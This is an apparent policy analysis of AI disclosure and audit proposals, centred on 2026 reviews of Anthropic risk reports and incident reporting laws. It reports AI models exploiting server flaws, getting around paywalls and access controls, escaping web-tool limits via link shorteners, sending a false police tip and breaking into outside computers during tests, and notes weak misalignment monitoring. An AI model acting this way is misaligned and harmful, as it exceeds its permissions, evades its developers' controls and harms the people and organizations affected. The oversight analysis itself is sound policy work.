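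METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

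Anthropic and METR reached the same verdict for different reasons, and the reasons matter more than the verdict because models have been improving quickly. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but limited ability is reassuring only until the models improve.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for each omission, since describing a hole in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it. But the public version made the monitoring look better than it was, and public readers had no way to discover this.

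METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the argument but not investigate whether the facts were right. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review, but the public could learn of METR's doubts only with Anthropic's permission.

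METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's first risk report on automated research, which covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can keep it safe. In May 2026, METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the public version in response, so the outside review had a direct, if modest, effect.

For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much more access, including extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models could plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy.

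METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so more access did not lead to a more open report. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than most companies have, because a faster race could make AI more dangerous. Readers can still learn METR's overall conclusions and that Anthropic made redactions, but they must trust METR on much of the reasoning.

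SB 53 requires none of this. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and, when it releases a model, how far they were involved, but it can comply even if their role was minimal. Illinois will require audits, but the auditors will check whether a developer followed its framework, whereas METR assessed whether the evidence showed that the risk was low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, notes how much it disclosed voluntarily. The disclosures include a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

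Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some outside scrutiny, joining Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). But there is no standard way to make such assessments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature while companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. METR's reviews support this. After reading a 186-page argument, the reviewers could say that it was inadequate, but they had to use their own judgment to say how large the risk was.

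### Did any law require Anthropic to report its models' actions?

On 9 October 2026, after worse incidents that summer, Anthropic announced that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web-browsing tool.

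Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. It called the real-world impact minimal. In one case in July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police learned of it about two months later and called the delay unacceptable, according to press reports in October.

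SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of these cases. Nobody was hurt, and nothing came near $1 billion in damage. The link-shortening cases come closest to the law's definition of a reportable incident, because Claude got around one of its developer's controls. To meet that definition, Claude would also have had to use deception against Anthropic and materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. If Anthropic covered the cases in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, it would have had to send the state a summary, which the public would not have seen.

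Other laws don't help much either:

- The EU's duty covers serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports go to the AI Office, not to the public.
- Breach notification laws cover only personal data and generally bind the organization that held it. A false police tip exposes nobody's records.
- By late October Anthropic had filed papers to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about material risks. A company can usually do that without describing each minor incident.
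- The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and their incident rules largely follow California's. A 72-hour deadline makes no difference to an event that a company need not report.

Anthropic presented the announcement as part of a voluntary effort to publish more often about its models' behavior. That description appears accurate from public information.

The more serious incidents that summer also became public mostly without a legal duty to disclose them. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' computers. The models were in cybersecurity tests and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a separate incident before Anthropic did. In nine of the institute's 43 test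 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

Anthropic had found its three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff came across tests that the search had missed, including a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside review thus led Anthropic to a break-in that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A reporting deadline could not have helped during that time, because SB 53's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident.

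A company that reports voluntarily also gets to interpret its own report. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the break-ins on the configuration mistake and not on its models' goals, but it later backed away from that explanation, as Mowshowitz recounts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' tendency to rationalize and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

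These disclosures led to changes. Anthropic strengthened its containment and monitoring and set out new practices for outside testers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But as with data breaches, a careless company can look safer than a careful one, because a rival that never searched its test records would have had nothing to announce or to report under SB 53.

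## Proposals for disclosure that can be checked

When AI models broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, the public mostly learned about it from the developers and had to take their word for what happened. Most proposals for better disclosure would let someone else check what a developer says. They differ over who should check and how much of the company's work that person should see.

### "Trust but verify"

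In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to lead a report on how California should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls its approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state should draw on developers' expertise because they understand their models best, but policymakers should set clear standards for what developers publish, and outsiders should be able to check those disclosures. The report also recommends protecting employees who report problems and collecting reports of harm after a model's release.

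SB 53 adopted much of this advice but doesn't require outside checks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later.

That will work only if developers make claims that could turn out to be false. If a developer writes only "we test our models for biological risks" in its framework, a regulator has almost nothing to check. If it also names the test, the score that triggers extra safeguards and the model's score, someone else can rerun the test.

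### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators already test some models before release, but they often have limited time, information and access to the models, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

Some of the most important details should stay confidential, so publishing more would not fully solve this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It also proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show what readers can and can't conclude from an audit. Without one, a company could present a week of testing as a full investigation.

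Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, has founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote these audits. He told Fortune (2026) that large customers might demand audits before buying a model, and that insurers or investors could also demand them. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business from such demands.

Anton Leicht, a policy writer, wants a few outsiders stationed at each developer at all times to read its internal messages and logs and question executives. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to train a model, long before its release.

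California may try this. AB 1 would assign state-chosen "embedded evaluators" to large developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). She introduced the bill on 7 December. It would also:

- require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they use a model internally, as well as before release
- widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026
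- cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 24 hours, and to one hour if lives are at imminent risk
- let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, for example to make a company disclose information about an incident.

Those orders could also suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

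The evaluators matter most because they would not have to wait for the company to find a problem. Anthropic overlooked a break-in by one of its models for about seven months. An evaluator with access to the test records could have searched them in that time, but might also have missed the break-in.

The bill has powerful supporters. It implements much of what the state recommended in November, including mandatory independent testing at every stage of a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz endorses AB 1, expects its technical flaws to be fixable, and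 lists several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who have welcomed it. They were giving their own views, and their employers may still oppose it.

### Licensed verifiers

The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. It would require large developers to have an outside auditor check every year whether they followed their own safety frameworks, much as Illinois will. The very largest developers would also need an assessment by an *independent verification organization*, a federally licensed private body that would judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. This goes further than Illinois's audit, which a company can pass by following a weak framework.

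The FRONTIER Act would also fix part of SB 53's definition of an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The bill would count any loss of control, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that existing state laws leave developers "grading their own homework". It compares verification to a crash test, but crash tests have an agreed speed, barrier and dummy, and nobody has agreed on the equivalents for a catastrophe caused by AI.

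The bill would license a verifier only if its methods could ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, because the expected loss is $100 million, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, because the expected loss is then $10 billion. METR's reviewers had to rely on their own judgment of how large Anthropic's risk was, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree about a model's risk by a factor of 100.

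Verifiers may also have reason to be lenient. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay them. X replaced a DSA auditor that had criticized it, which suggests that the danger is real. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this danger by making verifiers disclose their funding. It also revokes a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing.

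AB 1 avoids the problem by having the state assign evaluators. But FAI, a think tank, points out that officials have little reason to check whether a model has hidden objectives that favor them. Private evaluators would still be useful for that check.

California has begun to build a supply of auditors. In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws, one creating a framework for verification organizations and the other a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

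### Standard reports

In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed that AI developers publish regular reports modeled on those of social media companies. Because each social media company had chosen which figures to publish, the researchers wanted someone independent to decide what the AI reports contain, and every developer to use the same format and explain its methods. They drew the proposed contents from the 100 questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which several of them had helped create.

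This addresses the specification gap. Europe's experience with its standard template for removals suggests this would only partly help. The template made contradictions in companies' figures easier to notice but did not make the figures accurate.

AI developers would also need to agree on what to count. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the Hugging Face hack, and one company might report that as a single incident while another might report hundreds. Social media companies have the same problem when they count removals.

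Another California bill, SB 27, is based on a figure that is easier to measure. According to Newsweek, developers would report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the split. Computers keep detailed records of their use, so an auditor could check the total, but the categories are less reliable. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company under pressure to devote more computing power to safety could count that training as risk reduction.

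### AI incidents in securities filings

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to treat AI much as it treats cybersecurity. A listed company would report a material AI incident on Form 8-K within days, and describe its AI strategy, risks and oversight in its annual report. Their examples of incidents include systematic model failures, major outages and mistakes that a company has to correct for many customers. In earlier work with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, they argued that big digital platforms should also disclose operating facts that matter to investors.

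The main attraction is that the system already exists. Companies know how to file the forms, and investors can sue over false statements. Strauss and colleagues argue that current rules aren't enough. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that almost all were about business deals and financial results, with very little about risks.

Some companies may have had nothing material to report, so this doesn't prove that companies were hiding incidents. It is more telling that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, often in boilerplate language.

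The proposal's biggest weakness when it appeared in October 2025 was that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, didn't have to file these forms. Strauss and colleagues suggested reversing a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public partly solves this without a change in the law.

The materiality test is a more lasting problem. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police might not affect any investor's decisions, but it is the kind of behavior safety researchers want to know about. A company could also lose control of a model without any financial loss. Securities filings would therefore be a useful addition to safety reports but a poor replacement for them. The SEC is also considering shorter disclosures, so it looks unlikely to add an AI item for now.

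### Legal protection for outside testers

Independent researchers can test a released model without being invited, but they may break the developer's terms of service by trying to make it misbehave. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

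The California report recommends similar "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. With that protection, a tester could write her own requests to check a developer's claim that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, and publish a different figure if she found one, without risking a lawsuit.

Developers can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. A law could limit the protection to testers who report dangerous flaws privately and give the company time to fix them, as security researchers commonly do with software. Even with legal protection, outsiders can test only what a company has released, so they could not have discovered the break-ins that happened during internal tests.

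### How strong is the evidence?

An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by arguing that every transformative technology eventually gets inspectors, auditors and insurers from outside the companies that build it. Much of the case for these proposals consists of similar comparisons with other technologies, which are a good source of ideas but don't show that a particular check will work on AI.

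| Proposal | Gap it mainly addresses | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Trust but verify" | Enforcement | Mostly analogy, with case studies from consumer products and energy |
| Embedded evaluators | Enforcement | Some direct evidence from METR's reviews, but none on permanent evaluators |
| Licensed verifiers | Specification and enforcement | Analogy with crash tests and financial audits |
| Standard reports | Specification | Evidence from social media, with mixed results |
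| Securities filings | Outcome, through investors | Analogy with cyber incident reports, which became more informative |
| Legal protection for testers | Enforcement | Evidence that companies have cut off critics |

Outside access has the best direct evidence behind it. METR found weaknesses that ordinary readers could not have seen in Anthropic's argument, and preparing records for METR led Anthropic to discover the break-in it had missed. But Anthropic had volunteered to give METR access. A company forced to admit evaluators may help them less, and no one has yet tested how much they would find.

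### Trade secrets and security

A detailed public report can reveal a developer's methods to competitors and its weaknesses to attackers. Both are good reasons to let evaluators and regulators see more than the public does. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure way to submit assessments and let regulators set standards for justifying redactions.

Confidential access creates a security risk, because each extra person who can see a model's weights or an unfixed flaw is another target for spies. It also requires the public to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence, as happened when Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. It would help if the evaluator, not the company, had the final say on whether a redaction made the public version misleading.

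### The incentive not to look

A duty to report problems can give a company a reason not to look for them, because it only has to report the problems it finds. Shorter deadlines don't remove this incentive, since the clock starts only when a problem is found.

Embedded evaluators would help because they could search for problems even if the company chose not to. Lawmakers could also require developers to keep records of what their models do and to search those records regularly, so that failing to look would itself be a violation. Another option is to reduce penalties for problems that a company finds and reports itself, as the US Environmental Protection Agency has done for pollution since the 1990s. A similar policy might lead AI developers to report problems, though the EPA can also send inspectors, which makes hiding a violation riskier.

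### Should the rules cover companies or models?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI startups, argues that rules on how companies develop AI hurt small developers most. The firm has a financial interest in lighter rules, but it is right about any duty that applies to companies of every size, because small companies can least afford to comply.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that the duties depend on the size of a company's AI work, measured for example by its research and development spending, rather than on the features of a particular model. A startup would then be exempt even if it built on a powerful model. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would be covered.

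Their stronger argument is that a law that ties duties to a model's release would largely miss how a company guards its secrets and uses unreleased models. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests. The computing power used to train a model is also becoming a worse guide to how dangerous it is, because developers can get more ability from the same amount of training and can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer.

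In practice, lawmakers combine the two approaches. The table shows which developers would face the heavier duties.

| | Computing operations used to train a model | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| AB 1 | More than 10^25 | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
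| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

Whether a law uses revenue or spending can change which companies count as large. A company that spent $2 billion a year training a very capable model for its own use, and sold nothing, would not count as large under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, which use revenue. It would under AB 1, which uses spending. Spending is the better measure here because a model can be dangerous even if it has no customers.

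Thresholds based on company size will also miss some developers, because as training gets cheaper, a small company may be able to build next year what only the largest can build today. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to adjust thresholds and replace the measures they are based on. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which is a strange choice when more efficient methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

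The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act stress that it would spare startups and give developers one national standard, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But it would also override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reports, according to BillTrack50's summary. Depending on the final wording, those laws could include much of AB 1. The bill went to House committees in July, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January.

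### Standards and liability

Some critics think disclosure is the wrong instrument, because a developer could truthfully report that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that companies should have to take reasonable precautions and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, as New York's legislature had originally voted to require. It also proposes letting federal agencies set binding standards. California's November recommendations are similar on who should write the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has called on governments to set legal limits in 2027.

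As critics say, a duty to disclose cannot by itself stop a reckless company. But "unreasonable risk" is as hard to measure as the FRONTIER Act's "acceptable" level, and standards for ordinary precautions are much closer to being ready. For example, a rule could require developers to confirm before each dangerous test that the test environment has no internet connection. Such a rule would be easy to write, and compliance would be easy to inspect. Following it might have prevented the three break-ins that Anthropic first reported.

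Liability would let a company choose its own precautions and make it pay for the harm it causes. But a large enough catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit might not make it careful enough. LawAI therefore proposes compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would lose money if they underestimated a developer's risks. In another article, LawAI compares this to fire insurance, where an insurer that covers a whole neighborhood has more reason than any single homeowner to invest in preventing fires.

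Cyber insurance is a less encouraging comparison. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Insurers of businesses that use AI now have the same problem, because they can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. An insurer would need to know much more than that to price coverage for a frontier developer.
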